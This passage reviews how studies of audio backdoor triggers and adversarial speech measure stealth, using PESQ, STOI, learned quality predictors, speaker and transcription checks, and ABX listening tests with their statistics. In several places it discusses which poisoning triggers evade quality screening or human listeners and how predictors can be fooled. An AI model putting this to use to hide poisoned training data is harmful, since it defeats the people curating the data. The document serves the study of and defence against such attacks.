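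A short trigger lowers the PESQ score less when the recording is longer. Because PESQ's last step is a root mean square, the penalty shrinks with the square root of the recording's length, which is slower than it would shrink with a plain average. If a click takes one point off the score of a two-second recording, the same click takes about half a point off an eight-second one. Researchers can therefore get a better score for the same trigger by testing it on longer clips.

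STOI averages over segments and bands. In three seconds of continuous speech, a trigger lasting a tenth of a second falls within about a fifth of the segments. If it halves the correlation in five of the 15 bands in those segments, the overall score drops only to about 0.97.

STOI can stay high when an added sound is audible but leaves the words clear. For example, a continuous whistle on one note may fall almost entirely within one of STOI's 15 bands. Even if it reduced the correlation in that band to zero, the other 14 could still bring the average to 0.93. This is reasonable for a measure of intelligibility, because people can understand speech over a whistle, but an author can't use the score to judge whether listeners can hear the whistle.

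STOI can also fail on the single-word recordings that many backdoor papers use. It needs at least 30 frames after removing the silent ones, and a short word may not last that long. When too few frames remain, the Python package pystoi prints a warning and returns 0.00001. Including these results in an average would make the trigger seem more damaging than it is.

### Triggers that the scores get wrong in other ways

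Both scores use the strength of each frequency within short frames and discard its phase. Inverting a recording's polarity should therefore leave PESQ and STOI close to the maximum, which is an improvement on signal-to-noise ratio. But the scores can also miss phase changes that people hear. If a filter smears a sharp consonant over five milliseconds, most of the smear fits inside one of STOI's 25.6-millisecond frames. Xiong and colleagues' STOI result for their phase filter is therefore weak evidence about whether people can hear the filter's effect.

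Changes in timing cause the opposite error. If an attacker stretches a word to twice its length, PESQ can shift the longer version but cannot compress it, so it compares a vowel in one recording with a consonant in the other. STOI does not align the recordings at all, so its correlations would fall even if the speaker only sounded unhurried. Changes in pitch partly have the same effect, because raising the pitch of a voice moves its harmonics into different frequency bands, and PESQ counts them as added or missing sounds.

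A plausible additive trigger can also get a poor PESQ score. A dog's bark adds a lot of sound in bands where the clean recording had little, so it incurs PESQ's asymmetric penalty for added sound. Neither PESQ nor STOI models which sounds people expect to hear, so the low score doesn't show that listeners would find the bark suspicious.

### ViSQOL, PEAQ and log-spectral distance

Three other full-reference measures appear in audio research, and each has a different purpose.

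ViSQOL (virtual speech quality objective listener) measures the quality of speech sent over the internet. It divides the clean recording's spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, into patches and searches the other recording for the best match to each one. It then measures how similar the matched patches are and converts the result to a predicted opinion score. The search makes it more tolerant of timing shifts than a fixed comparison. A separate audio mode covers music and uses a higher sampling rate, so it can include frequencies that PESQ leaves out.

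PEAQ (perceptual evaluation of audio quality) is a measure for high-quality audio codecs. ITU (2023) specifies a basic version, which models the ear with a frequency transform, and an advanced version, which adds a bank of filters. Both predict how expert listeners would grade small impairments when comparing a recording with the original, from 0 for an imperceptible difference to −4 for a very annoying one. PEAQ is therefore designed to measure something closer to discriminability than PESQ is. But its developers fitted it to codec faults, so a grade near 0 for a bark or a change of pitch would be an extrapolation.

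Log-spectral distance is a much simpler calculation. If X(m, k) and Y(m, k) are the strengths of frequency k in frame m of the two recordings, then

LSD = average over m of √( average over k of (20 log₁₀ (X(m, k) / Y(m, k)))² )

The result is in decibels, and lower is better. Engineers use it to check how accurately a codec or other speech system reproduces a spectrum. It detects volume changes that PESQ misses. For example, turning a recording down to 0.9 of its amplitude gives a distance of 0.9 dB. But it has no model of masking or of the threshold of hearing, so an inaudible rise at one frequency counts as much as an equal rise, in decibels, in the middle of the speech.

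### What published PESQ scores can support

Kong and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Audio*, used PESQ to assess messages hidden in speech. They took 100 three-second clips and added noise to each until the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed it as a chosen phrase, such as "call the police". They call this a backdoor, but such clips are usually called adversarial examples because nothing is planted during training. The mean PESQ was 3.598, compared with 2.351 for an older method that spreads hidden data across the spectrum.

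This supports the claim that their method damages the sound less than the older one. They also say that people can barely hear the noise, but they did not report a listening test, and the score gives reason to doubt this. An unchanged recording scores about 4.5, so the noise lowered the score by almost a full point. If 3.598 is a raw narrowband score, it converts to a predicted rating of about 3.7, between "fair" and "good".

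As further evidence, Kong and Zhang plotted the waveform of the clip with the lowest PESQ over the original. The two lines nearly coincided, even in a section magnified 30 times. But this is only a visual version of a signal-to-noise comparison, and noise too small to see on a plot can still be audible as hiss. The plot is better evidence against judging audibility by eye, since the clip with the worst score looked almost identical to the original.

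*FoolHD* (Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) reports a higher average score, 4.37, for speech altered to mislead a speaker-identification model, again without a backdoor. That is close enough to the maximum to suggest very little loss of telephone quality. The researchers had reduced all the audio to 8,000 samples per second to suit the model, which confined both the attack and the score to frequencies below 4,000 Hz, so we can't tell from this score how the method would sound in full-range audio.

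Shamsabadi and colleagues also measured the distance between recordings with a neural network that other researchers had trained on people's judgements of whether pairs of recordings sounded alike. The distance is 0 for identical recordings and about 5 between speech and random noise. The new attack scored much better than an older one on PESQ (4.37 against 3.36) but only slightly better on the network's distance (0.97 against 1.05, with standard deviations of about 0.8).

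One possible reason is that the new attack had an advantage on PESQ. While creating each recording, it minimised changes to features that describe the spectrum on an ear-like frequency scale, and PESQ compares recordings on a similar scale. When Shamsabadi and colleagues instead minimised the squared difference between the waveforms, the average PESQ was only 1.44, and the learned distance was also much worse, at 2.93. The ear-like features therefore improved both scores, but a score is less independent evidence when an attacker has optimised something close to it.

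### The puzzle in the rhythm study

The PESQ results in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* are harder to interpret. Its triggers stretch or squeeze the spoken part of a recording, and a neural network called a vocoder then turns the altered spectrogram back into sound. Silence at either end keeps the total length the same. The paper reports a PESQ of 2.37 for stretched speech and 2.25 for squeezed speech, and argues that both are close to the 2.43 of benign samples, though elsewhere it gives the benign score as nearly 2.50.

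A benign recording compared with itself should get a PESQ score of 4.5 or slightly more. The paper does not name the reference for any of its scores, but the benign row probably compares each recording with something else. In another column of the same table, an automatic speaker check matched the voices in 99.2% of the benign pairs, and it would match every time if each recording were paired with itself.

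It might compare the original with a copy that had passed through the vocoder without a change in rhythm. A vocoder can preserve the words and the voice while altering enough detail to lower PESQ to around 2.4. The scores might instead come from software that estimates PESQ from a single recording, so 2.43 could reflect the noise in the original clips. The paper doesn't provide enough information to decide.

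The other scores are also unlikely to come from a standard comparison with the clean original. PESQ cannot align speech that an attacker has stretched to twice its length or squeezed to half, so if the stealth test used the main attack's settings, the rhythm triggers should score far below an untouched recording. An ultrasonic tone should hardly affect PESQ, because the software accepts only 8,000 or 16,000 samples per second and neither rate can represent a 21 kHz tone. Yet the ultrasonic trigger and the three others that add a sound or pattern scored between 1.04 and 2.06, below both rhythm triggers.

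A conversion error could account for the ultrasonic result. If software reduces a recording to 16,000 samples per second without first filtering out frequencies above 8 kHz, a 21 kHz tone becomes an audible one at 5 kHz. PESQ would then correctly lower the score for a tone that the attacker meant to be inaudible. Either way, the small gap between 2.37 and 2.43 is not good evidence that stretched speech sounds like the original. To make the scores usable, the paper would need to name the reference file, the sampling rate and the version of PESQ, and give the score for an unchanged recording compared with itself.

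## What do learned quality predictors and automatic checks add?

PESQ and STOI need the clean original, and both become unreliable when a trigger changes the timing of speech. Learned quality predictors avoid these problems by computing a no-reference score, which uses only the poisoned sample. Researchers also use software to check whether the words and the speaker are still recognisable, and some have begun to prompt language models that accept audio. These methods are practical to run on thousands of recordings, but their developers built them for other purposes, which limits what they can show about stealth.

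### How a network learns to rate speech

To build a quality predictor, researchers ask listeners to rate thousands of recordings, then train a neural network to predict each recording's mean opinion score, the same average rating, on a five-point scale, that PESQ predicts. The network can then score recordings that nobody has rated, but it is most reliable on sounds like those in its training set.

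*NISQA* (Mittag, Naderi and colleagues, 2021) is a quality predictor trained for telephone and internet calls. Its training recordings contained lost data packets, clipping, compression and background noise, and some came from real calls during which someone typed on a keyboard or opened a window. NISQA converts a recording into a mel spectrogram, which discards phase and gives the strength over time of 48 frequency bands spaced to approximate human hearing. It then analyses overlapping stretches of 150 milliseconds and combines the results using learned weights, because a few bad moments can spoil a call that is good on average. Besides overall quality, it estimates noisiness, coloration (an unnatural tone), discontinuity and loudness.

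UTMOS comes from research on synthetic speech. Saeki, Xin and colleagues (2022) built it using 4,974 English clips from 175 speech-synthesis and voice-conversion systems, with about eight ratings per clip. They started from wav2vec 2.0, a network that had learned general features of speech from audiobooks. The network takes the waveform as input, so phase can affect the score. UTMOS scores each short frame and averages the results, which may dilute the effect of a brief trigger.

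Saeki and colleagues also added copies of the clips to the training set with the pitch changed by up to three semitones or the speed by up to 10%, and gave each copy the original clip's score. This suited their purpose, because a good synthetic voice still sounds good when its pitch is slightly higher. But it trained UTMOS to give similar scores to clips that a listener could easily tell apart by comparing them with the original. A trigger that raises the pitch by two semitones could therefore score almost as well as clean speech.

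*Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks* (Cooper, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the predictor now known as SSL-MOS, which was trained on the same ratings. It also starts from wav2vec 2.0, but simply averages the features over the whole clip and converts the average to a score. Because UTMOS and SSL-MOS share much of their training, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and NISQA.

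Cooper and colleagues then tried their predictor on other listening tests without retraining it. For single clips, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings fell from 0.87 on the original test to 0.47 on one where people judged whether a voice was human or machine-generated. That question measures something closer to suspicion than to quality. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most clips in the second test had only one rating, and individual listeners are hard to predict. On Chinese synthetic speech the correlation was 0.55, but the typical error was about 1.9 points on a five-point scale, so a predictor can rank unfamiliar recordings moderately well and still get their scores badly wrong.

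Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2020) built a predictor, *DNSMOS*, to evaluate programs that remove background noise. Their second version, *DNSMOS P.835* (2021), separately scores the speech, the background noise and the overall sound. The background score might help with additive triggers such as a whistle, which could lower that score while leaving the speech score high.

All four predictors estimate how good speech sounds, not whether somebody has changed it. If an attacker converts one clear voice into another, the score can stay high even though any listener could tell the two voices apart. A recording from a noisy street can score low without containing a trigger. The useful figure is therefore the change in score between the clean and poisoned versions of the same recordings.

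### Distances learned from barely audible differences

A learned distance is a full-reference score that comes closer to measuring discriminability. In *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) asked online listeners to judge pairs of recordings. They altered recordings with noise, reverberation and compression, and adjusted the amount to find the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a listener can detect. They then trained a network, DPAM, to give a distance that matched the judgements. Shamsabadi and colleagues reported a learned distance of this kind for their adversarial speech.

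DPAM is trained for the right task, but only on the alterations that its listeners heard. According to *CDPAM* (2021), which describes a successor, DPAM correlates well with human judgement for small changes but needs a large set of judgements to work well on unfamiliar kinds of change. To reduce this need, CDPAM first trains a network to represent audio in general, then fits it to the just-noticeable differences. A small DPAM distance would be good evidence that people can't hear a faint hiss, but weaker evidence that they can't hear a pitch change or a phase filter, because neither resembles the noise, reverberation and compression in the training pairs.

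### Seven triggers and three predictors

Xiong and colleagues used three no-reference predictors to compare their phase filter, GDBack, with six earlier triggers. PaddingBack pads a short part of the recording, Speed Master changes the speed of the speech, and ASMA makes the volume rise and fall. PhaseBack writes fixed phase values into a few low frequencies, while StealthPhase copies a phase pattern from other speech into the high frequencies. PBSM, by Cai and colleagues, raises the pitch and adds a masked high-pitched signal. The table gives the mean score for each trigger and, in brackets, the share of recordings that scored above 3.

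| Recordings | UTMOS | NISQA | SSL-MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 4.08 (99.4%) | 4.07 (94.7%) | 4.31 (99.5%) |
| PaddingBack | 3.99 (99.2%) | 4.04 (93.9%) | 4.31 (99.4%) |
| PBSM | 1.29 (0.0%) | 1.85 (1.1%) | 3.14 (44.9%) |
| Speed Master | 3.53 (86.3%) | 3.73 (90.5%) | 4.13 (95.0%) |
| ASMA | 3.64 (94.7%) | 3.97 (92.7%) | 4.29 (98.5%) |
| PhaseBack | 3.92 (97.8%) | 3.78 (87.4%) | 4.28 (97.4%) |
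| StealthPhase | 3.98 (98.4%) | 4.06 (94.4%) | 4.29 (99.7%) |
| GDBack | 4.03 (99.0%) | 4.08 (94.6%) | 4.28 (99.6%) |

NISQA rates GDBack 0.01 higher than clean speech. The filter is unlikely to have improved the recordings, so NISQA probably detected no meaningful change. This is expected, because NISQA discards phase and the trigger ideally changes nothing else. Xiong and colleagues point out that mel spectrograms reveal little about their filter, and they treat this as a limitation of inspecting audio by eye. NISQA takes a mel spectrogram as its input, so it has largely the same limitation.

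The other two predictors take the waveform as input, which makes their results more informative. GDBack loses 0.05 points on UTMOS and 0.03 on SSL-MOS, which suggests little loss of quality. Among the three phase triggers, it scores highest on UTMOS but lowest on SSL-MOS, by 0.01 points. The paper gives no measure of spread, so such small differences can't establish a ranking.

ASMA shows that a high score is a poor guide to whether listeners can tell the modified audio from the original. In this comparison, it varied the amplitude between 0.3 and 2.0 times the original, a range of about 16 dB. A listener comparing the two versions would very probably hear the volume change, yet the SSL-MOS score fell by only 0.02. SSL-MOS rates how good speech sounds, and the speech remained clear.

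Xiong and colleagues report no listening test. Besides the predictors, they offer spectrograms and waveforms, which they compared by eye, and measures of whether the words remained intelligible. Together, this evidence makes a reasonable case that GDBack leaves speech intelligible and in good condition, but it doesn't show whether people can hear the filter.

### Is PBSM natural or badly damaged?

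Both predictors give PBSM the lowest score of the seven triggers, but the scores are far apart. Its UTMOS score is 1.29, close to "bad", while its SSL-MOS score is 3.14, slightly above "fair". The two predictors differ by 1.85 points even though they were trained on the same ratings. Neither was trained on natural speech with a high-pitched signal inserted into it, so at least one of them must be extrapolating poorly.

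Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had reported nearly the opposite result in *PBSM*, after playing 20 poisoned samples to each of 20 volunteers. They report that 95% of the volunteers found the recordings natural and intelligible, one found a few of them unintelligible, and nobody noticed the inserted signal. In 2023, Cai and colleagues asked ten people whether five clips from each attack sounded natural, and PBSM's "natural" rate was 98%, or 49 of 50 answers if everyone judged every clip. These listeners had no clean original for comparison, so the results show how rarely the clips seemed suspicious, not whether listeners could tell them from the originals.

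A third group of listeners gave ratings between those of the other two. In *SPBA*, Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) played poisoned samples together with their clean originals to ten people, who scored them from 0 to 5. PBSM averaged 3.72, which was 0.40 below the 4.12 for clean speech. The corresponding drops in predicted scores were 2.79 for UTMOS, 2.22 for NISQA and 1.17 for SSL-MOS. Yao and colleagues blamed PBSM's lower score on harmful changes to the spectrogram and the pitch of the voice.

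Xiong and colleagues raised the pitch by five semitones, as Cai and colleagues had, but they used three-second excerpts of speech instead of one-second command words. A raised pitch might sound less odd in a single word because the listener has less time to notice that the voice is unusual.

The inserted signals may also differ. Xiong and colleagues report inserting a 100-millisecond segment. In the 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues, 100 milliseconds is the length of the loud stretch of speech that the program searches for, and the paper doesn't give the length of the inserted signal. The 2022 paper describes a signal lasting milliseconds beside a loud stretch of at least 200 milliseconds. If Xiong and colleagues inserted a much longer signal than the original listeners heard, it would be easier to notice and could lower the scores. None of the three papers gives the signal's loudness, which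 also affects whether the speech can mask it.

The low scores therefore don't refute the listening results, which came from different recordings, but they do give a reason to doubt that PBSM sounds natural in longer speech. The samples of 20 and 10 listeners are too small to remove that doubt, and Cai and colleagues had chosen five semitones partly by testing how it sounded to people. Playing both versions to the same listeners would do more to resolve the question than using another predictor.

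Cai and colleagues also claimed in 2023 that PBSM can bypass machine detection. They tested it against fine-tuning and pruning, which try to repair a backdoored model, and against a filter that removes high-pitched signals. They did not test it against a program that flags poisoned samples, but they argued that a search for repeated clips would fail because the inserted signal changes position from one recording to the next.

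A quality predictor could serve as a crude program of that kind. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, a curator who rejected every recording with a UTMOS score of 3 or lower would have removed all of the PBSM recordings and only 0.6% of the clean ones. The same threshold with NISQA would have removed 98.9% of the PBSM recordings and 5.3% of the clean ones, and with SSL-MOS it would have removed just over half of the PBSM recordings. Against GDBack, the UTMOS rule would have removed only 1.0% of the recordings. It would also reject more clean speech in a noisier dataset. Still, PBSM fails this simple check in this setting, so the claim that it evades machines needs at least that qualification.

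### Checking the words and the voice

To test whether speech keeps its content, researchers run a transcription program on the clean and poisoned samples and compare the results with the correct text. The word error rate is

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words that the program replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct text. The character error rate applies the same formula to letters.

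Xiong and colleagues transcribed 1,000 recordings with the speech recogniser Whisper. GDBack raised the word error rate from 6.48% to 6.73%, or about one extra error in 400 words. The character error rate fell slightly, from 2.74% to 2.69%, so neither change suggests that the filter made the words harder to recognise. STOI, which discards phase, was 0.9933. These results support the claim that the words stayed intelligible, but words can be clear even when a trigger is plainly audible. Developers also train speech recognisers to cope with background noise. A recogniser may also mistranscribe an unusual accent or speaking style that sounds natural to people.

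A speaker-identity check converts each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. If the lists for the clean and poisoned samples are similar enough, the software reports the same speaker. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* used such a check alongside its puzzling PESQ scores. The check can detect voice conversion, but it may miss a beep between words because the voice is still the same. It can also flag a poisoned sample that would fool people, because a curator who has never heard the speaker cannot tell that a natural-sounding voice belongs to someone else.

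Yao and colleagues used Qwen-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as well as text, as an automatic judge. Their attack uses speech-generation software to repeat the original words in a different voice or with a different emotion, such as anger. For the emotional triggers, they asked the model to classify the speech as angry, happy or sad. For the voice triggers, they asked whether two recordings came from the same speaker.

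They report the answers as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of real cases the judge found with the share of its detections that were correct. The emotional triggers scored between 0.97 and 0.98, and the voice triggers about 0.74 for the female voice and 0.75 for the male one. A high score means that the judge could recognise the intended trigger, which helps confirm that the generator worked but is almost the opposite of showing that the trigger is hidden. An angry voice may not arouse suspicion, since people do get angry, but the F1 score doesn't measure that.

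The wording of the questions also limits the results. The list of emotions did not include "neutral", although Yao and colleagues describe most of the original speech as neutral, so the judge had to pick an emotion for every clip. The lower scores for voices are hard to interpret, because the software may have imitated the voices poorly or Qwen-Audio may be poor at comparing speakers. Testing Qwen-Audio on genuine pairs of recordings from the same person would help separate these explanations. To measure suspicion, researchers would have to ask the model whether anything seemed wrong with a recording and compare its answers with people's.

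### Moving a score with a change that few people notice

A quality predictor is a neural network, and small changes designed to mislead it can succeed. Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) showed this for DNSMOS P.835 in *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*. For each recording, they searched for added noise that would push the predictor towards a false score while changing the spectrum as little as possible. They kept the peak of the noise at least 30 dB below the peak of the speech. The target score was 1 if the original score was above 3, and 5 otherwise.

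In one example, adding noise at −36 dB lowered the scores for speech, background and overall quality from 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 to about 1, nearly the worst possible rating, without any comparable change in the recording's sound. An attacker might use the same method to raise the score of a damaged recording. This concern does not apply to GDBack's scores, because Xiong and colleagues used a fixed filter that they did not tune to any predictor.

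Lin and colleagues retrained the predictor on altered recordings paired with the original scores. On new test recordings, this cut the average error that the noise caused by more than half but did not eliminate it.

Thirty-five participants listened to 30 pairs of recordings in a test of whether people could hear the noise. In 21 pairs one recording contained the noise, and in the other nine the two recordings were identical. Participants could replay each pair as often as they liked before answering "identical" or "different". No pair got more than ten "different" answers, and one of the two pairs that got ten was an identical pair.

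Each participant answered between 8 and 17 pairs correctly. Lin and colleagues compared these totals with 15, the average expected from random guessing. Even the best participant did not score significantly above chance (p = 0.23), and the researchers concluded that the noise was probably imperceptible.

But the participants favoured "identical", so their answers were not like coin tosses. Someone who answered "identical" every time would get only nine pairs right, and someone who answered "different" at random for a fifth of the pairs would average about 11. A participant who correctly recognised all nine identical pairs and heard the noise in six of the others would score 15. This analysis treats that score as guessing, although every "different" answer was right.

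At least 25 of the 35 participants called each pair identical, which suggests that most people did not find the noise obvious, but not that nobody could hear it. A better analysis would compare how often participants answered "different" for the altered pairs and for the identical ones.

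## What can an ABX test prove?

In an ABX test, researchers play people the clean and poisoned samples to measure directly whether they can tell which is which. A score well above guessing is good evidence that listeners can hear the trigger, but a score close to guessing is much weaker evidence that they can't, because a short test will often miss a difference that people hear only some of the time.

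### How a trial works

Suppose an attacker has mixed a faint whistle into a recording of "yes". In an ABX test, the listener hears two clips, A and B, one clean and one with the whistle. Software then picks one of them at random and plays it again as X, and the listener says whether X is A or B. Someone who can't hear the whistle will be right half the time by chance. W. A. Munson and Mark Gardner of Bell Labs described the procedure in 1950, and engineers now often use it to check whether people can hear the effects of audio compression.

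The software makes a new random choice for every trial, and neither the listener nor the person running the test knows the answers, so the listener can't score well just by expecting to hear a difference. The listener also doesn't need to know what the trigger is or which clip is the original, which is useful for transformation triggers. A listener may hear that two voices differ slightly in pitch but not know which one the attacker changed, and an ABX test will still show that the listener can tell the voices apart.

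Listeners can use any difference between the files, including one that has nothing to do with the trigger. If the attacker's software also adds a click at the start of the clip, people may match X by the click. Researchers can avoid this by running the clean sample through the same software with the trigger switched off. Someone who answers without listening will score about 50%, just like someone who can't hear the trigger, so researchers should also include a few pairs with an obvious difference to tell the two apart.

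### Other tests, and why their scores differ

In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the listener hears both versions and picks the one with the trigger, or the one that sounds more natural. Chance is again 50%. The test works well if the listener knows what to listen for, but someone who hears a small difference in pitch may still have to guess which version is the original.

In a same-different test, the listener hears two clips and says whether they are identical. Some pairs must be identical, because otherwise a listener who always answers "different" would get a perfect score. Even then, the result depends partly on how sure listeners want to be before they answer "different".

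Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a listener can tell two kinds of sound apart, from response bias, which is a readiness to give one answer rather than the other. The simplest case is a listener who hears one clip at a time and says whether it contains the whistle. Let H be the share of poisoned samples to which they answer yes, and F the share of clean samples to which they answer yes. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

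d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area below it. The theory assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression that varies randomly. A d′ of 0 means that clean and poisoned samples give the same impressions on average, and a d′ of 1 means that the averages are one standard deviation apart. The usual measure of response bias is

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

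which is positive for a listener who is reluctant to answer yes.

Suppose one listener answers yes to 30% of the poisoned samples and 10% of the clean ones, while another answers yes to 90% and 70%. Both have the same sensitivity (d′ = 0.76), but their biases are 0.90 and −0.90. If half the samples are poisoned, each listener gets 60% right. A third listener with the same sensitivity and no bias would get 65% right.

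Bias is less of a problem in an ABX test, because listeners have little reason to prefer A to B and the random choice of X makes each equally likely to be correct. But the percentage correct still needs care, as Boley and Lester (2009), in *Statistical Analysis of ABX Results Using Signal Detection Theory*, recognised by applying the theory to these tests. An ABX trial is harder than a forced choice between two clips. The listener in effect has to judge which of A and B contains the trigger, and then judge whether X contains it. They choose correctly if both judgements are right or both are wrong. For an unbiased listener, a standard model gives

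forced choice: share correct = Φ(d′/√2)

ABX: share correct = Φ(d′/√2) · Φ(d′/2) + Φ(−d′/√2) · Φ(−d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

| d′ | Correct in a two-alternative forced choice | Correct in an ABX test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 53% |
| 1 | 76% | 60% |
| 2 | 92% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 92% |

These figures assume that the listener hears each clip once and knows what kind of difference to expect. Replaying the clips can help, and other models of how people compare sounds give slightly different percentages. Even so, an ABX score of 53% looks like guessing, though the same person might be right 64% of the time in a forced choice. Authors who compare the two scores directly will tend to conclude that the trigger in the ABX study is harder to hear.

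### What 16 trials can show

The Hydrogenaudio Knowledgebase, a reference site for people who run listening tests, describes 16 trials as a generally agreed balance between collecting evidence and tiring the listener. If the listener is guessing, the probability of at least k correct answers in n trials is

P = Σ C(n, j) / 2ⁿ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are correct. For 12 or more out of 16, this is 2,517 / 65,536, or 0.038. Because it is below the conventional limit of 0.05, researchers would call 12 correct answers significantly above chance. The calculation is one-sided, meaning that it counts only high scores as evidence that someone can hear the trigger.

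A listener who really hears the whistle on 40% of trials and guesses on the rest will be right on all of the former and, on average, half of the latter, for a true accuracy of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. Yet they will reach 12 out of 16 in only 45% of tests. In the other 55%, a researcher would report that the result was "not significantly above chance", even though the listener can hear the trigger.

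| Trials on which the listener hears the trigger | True accuracy | Probability of scoring at least 12 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 55% | 9% |
| 20% | 60% | 17% |
| 40% | 70% | 45% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% |

A stricter threshold makes such misses more common. The threshold on the Hydrogenaudio page is 13 correct answers, which someone guessing reaches in about 1% of tests. The listener who hears the whistle on 40% of trials reaches it in only 25% of tests.

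A type 1 error is concluding that people can hear a difference when they can't, and a type 2 error is missing a difference that they can hear. Leventhal (1986), in *Type 1 and Type 2 Errors in the Statistical Analysis of Listening Tests*, applied this distinction to disputes about hi-fi equipment and warned that the risk of a type 2 error could be large, and much larger than the risk of a type 1 error, which biased such tests against people who believed they could hear subtle differences. In a letter to the hi-fi magazine Stereophile, Leventhal blamed short tests analysed at the 0.05 level, not the ABX procedure itself.

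Sixteen trials are enough if the listener's true accuracy is close to 90%, as a reply in Stereophile pointed out and the last row of the table shows. But an attacker who wants a stealthy trigger will try to make it much harder to hear than that. Researchers need about 37 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 70%, and about 155 for an accuracy of 60%.

Even a score of exactly 8 out of 16 is compatible with any true accuracy up to 72%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit.

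### Ruling out an audible difference

An author who wants to claim that people can't hear a trigger needs an equivalence test. This checks whether listeners' accuracy is significantly below a level the author considers too high, rather than whether it is significantly above 50%. The author has to choose that level, ideally before collecting the answers, because no finite test can show that accuracy is exactly 50%.

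A limit of 55% corresponds to a listener who hears the trigger on one trial in ten. If listeners are really guessing, the number of trials needed to rule out 55% or more is roughly

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 620

The first number in the formula allows a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the trigger inaudible, and the second gives an inaudible trigger an 80% chance of passing. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single guess, and the 0.05 is the gap between 50% and 55%. The trigger would pass if listeners got no more than 320 of the 620 trials right, or 51.6%. With a limit of 60%, the researchers would need only about 150 trials, because the number of trials needed falls with the square of the gap.

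A result can be significantly above chance and still pass an equivalence test. If listeners got 52.5% of 5,000 independent trials right, they would very probably be hearing something, but the study could also rule out an accuracy as high as 55%. The sensible conclusion would be that people can hear the trigger, but only rarely.

The limit also has to suit the kind of test. An ABX accuracy of 55% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7 in the model above, and a listener with that sensitivity would be right about 69% of the time in a two-alternative forced choice. A forced choice could therefore be better for ruling out even slight audibility, provided that listeners know what the trigger sounds like.

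### What an average can hide

Suppose researchers test 20 poisoned clips, and every listener hears the trigger in two of them and guesses on the other 18. The average accuracy is 55%. It is also 55% if two out of 20 listeners hear the trigger in every clip while the rest guess, or if every listener hears it on a random tenth of the trials and guesses on the others.

If people can hear the trigger in only two clips, an attacker could discard those clips. If only two listeners can hear it, a company that checks its training data could have those two do the checking. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting scores for each clip and each listener. A listener who gets all 20 clips right is almost certainly not guessing, since a guesser would do so about once in a million tests.

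Less extreme individual scores are harder to interpret. If 20 people each guess on all 16 trials, there is a 54% chance that at least one of them gets 12 or more right. The best response is to give that person a new set of trials, because a lucky guesser will probably fall back towards 50%, while someone who can hear the difference won't.

Differences between clips and people also affect how many answers a study needs. If 31 people each judge the same 20 clips, their 620 answers are not independent. Someone with good hearing will tend to do well on many clips, and many people will do well on a clip where the trigger falls in a silence. If answers from the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the 620 answers carry about as much information as 318 independent ones. Correlation between different people's answers to the same clip can reduce that number further.

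*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports an ABX test of adversarial noise that makes noise-removal programs output gibberish. It does not involve a backdoor. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers each compared 12 pairs of five-second clips, plus two pairs with noise strong enough to serve as an attention check. They averaged 59% accuracy on the 12 main pairs. If the 180 answers were independent, the probability of scoring at least this high by guessing would be about 0.01.

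Schwarzer and colleagues did not treat the answers as independent, because all listeners judged the same clips. They used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data at random, and resampled both listeners and clips. This gave a one-sided lower limit of 47.8%, so average accuracy was not significantly above 50%. They described the noise as generally imperceptible, but noted that accuracy varied substantially between listeners and clips and that a less conservative test might have found a significant result.

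The bootstrap was a good choice, but it shows only that the study was too small to determine whether the noise was perceptible. An ABX accuracy of 59% corresponds to about 75% in a forced-choice test, which is a common definition of a just-noticeable difference.

### Altered synthetic speech

Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, used an ABX test to support a claim of stealth for adversarial examples rather than a backdoor. They altered synthetic speech that imitated a victim's voice to get it past both a speaker-verification system and a program that detects fake speech.

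In each trial, A and B were the synthetic clip and its altered version, in random order. Kassis and Hengartner used 25 pairs and recruited 20 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Nineteen finished all 25 trials and one stopped after 20, which gave 495 answers. Only workers with an approval rating of at least 95% could take part. The trials were shuffled for each person so that fatigue would not always affect the same pairs.

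They calculated the share of correct answers for each pair and tested whether the average of the 25 shares differed from 50%. The average was 54% (95% confidence interval 48.6% to 59.4%, p = 0.142). They correctly concluded that there was not enough evidence to reject random guessing. They also concluded that this established the attack's ability to fool human listeners, which does not follow.

The interval includes 50%, but also 59%, the accuracy of someone who hears the difference on nearly a fifth of trials and guesses on the rest. The one-sided upper confidence bound is about 58.5%, so the study passes an equivalence test with a limit of 60% but fails one with a limit of 55%. This supports the claim that the difference was hard for these listeners to hear, but not that it was inaudible.

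The p-value is also two-sided, so it counts unusually low scores as well as high ones as evidence against guessing. The one-sided value is about 0.07. Treating all 495 answers as independent would lower the one-sided value to roughly 0.04, but this ignores differences between clips and people. Whether the result falls below the conventional 0.05 limit depends on these choices, so it is weak evidence either for or against guessing.

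The published figures show little sign that a few very audible pairs raised the average. The confidence interval implies that the scores of the 25 pairs had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and guessing alone would produce about 11. But with around 20 answers per pair, the study could easily have missed moderate differences between pairs.

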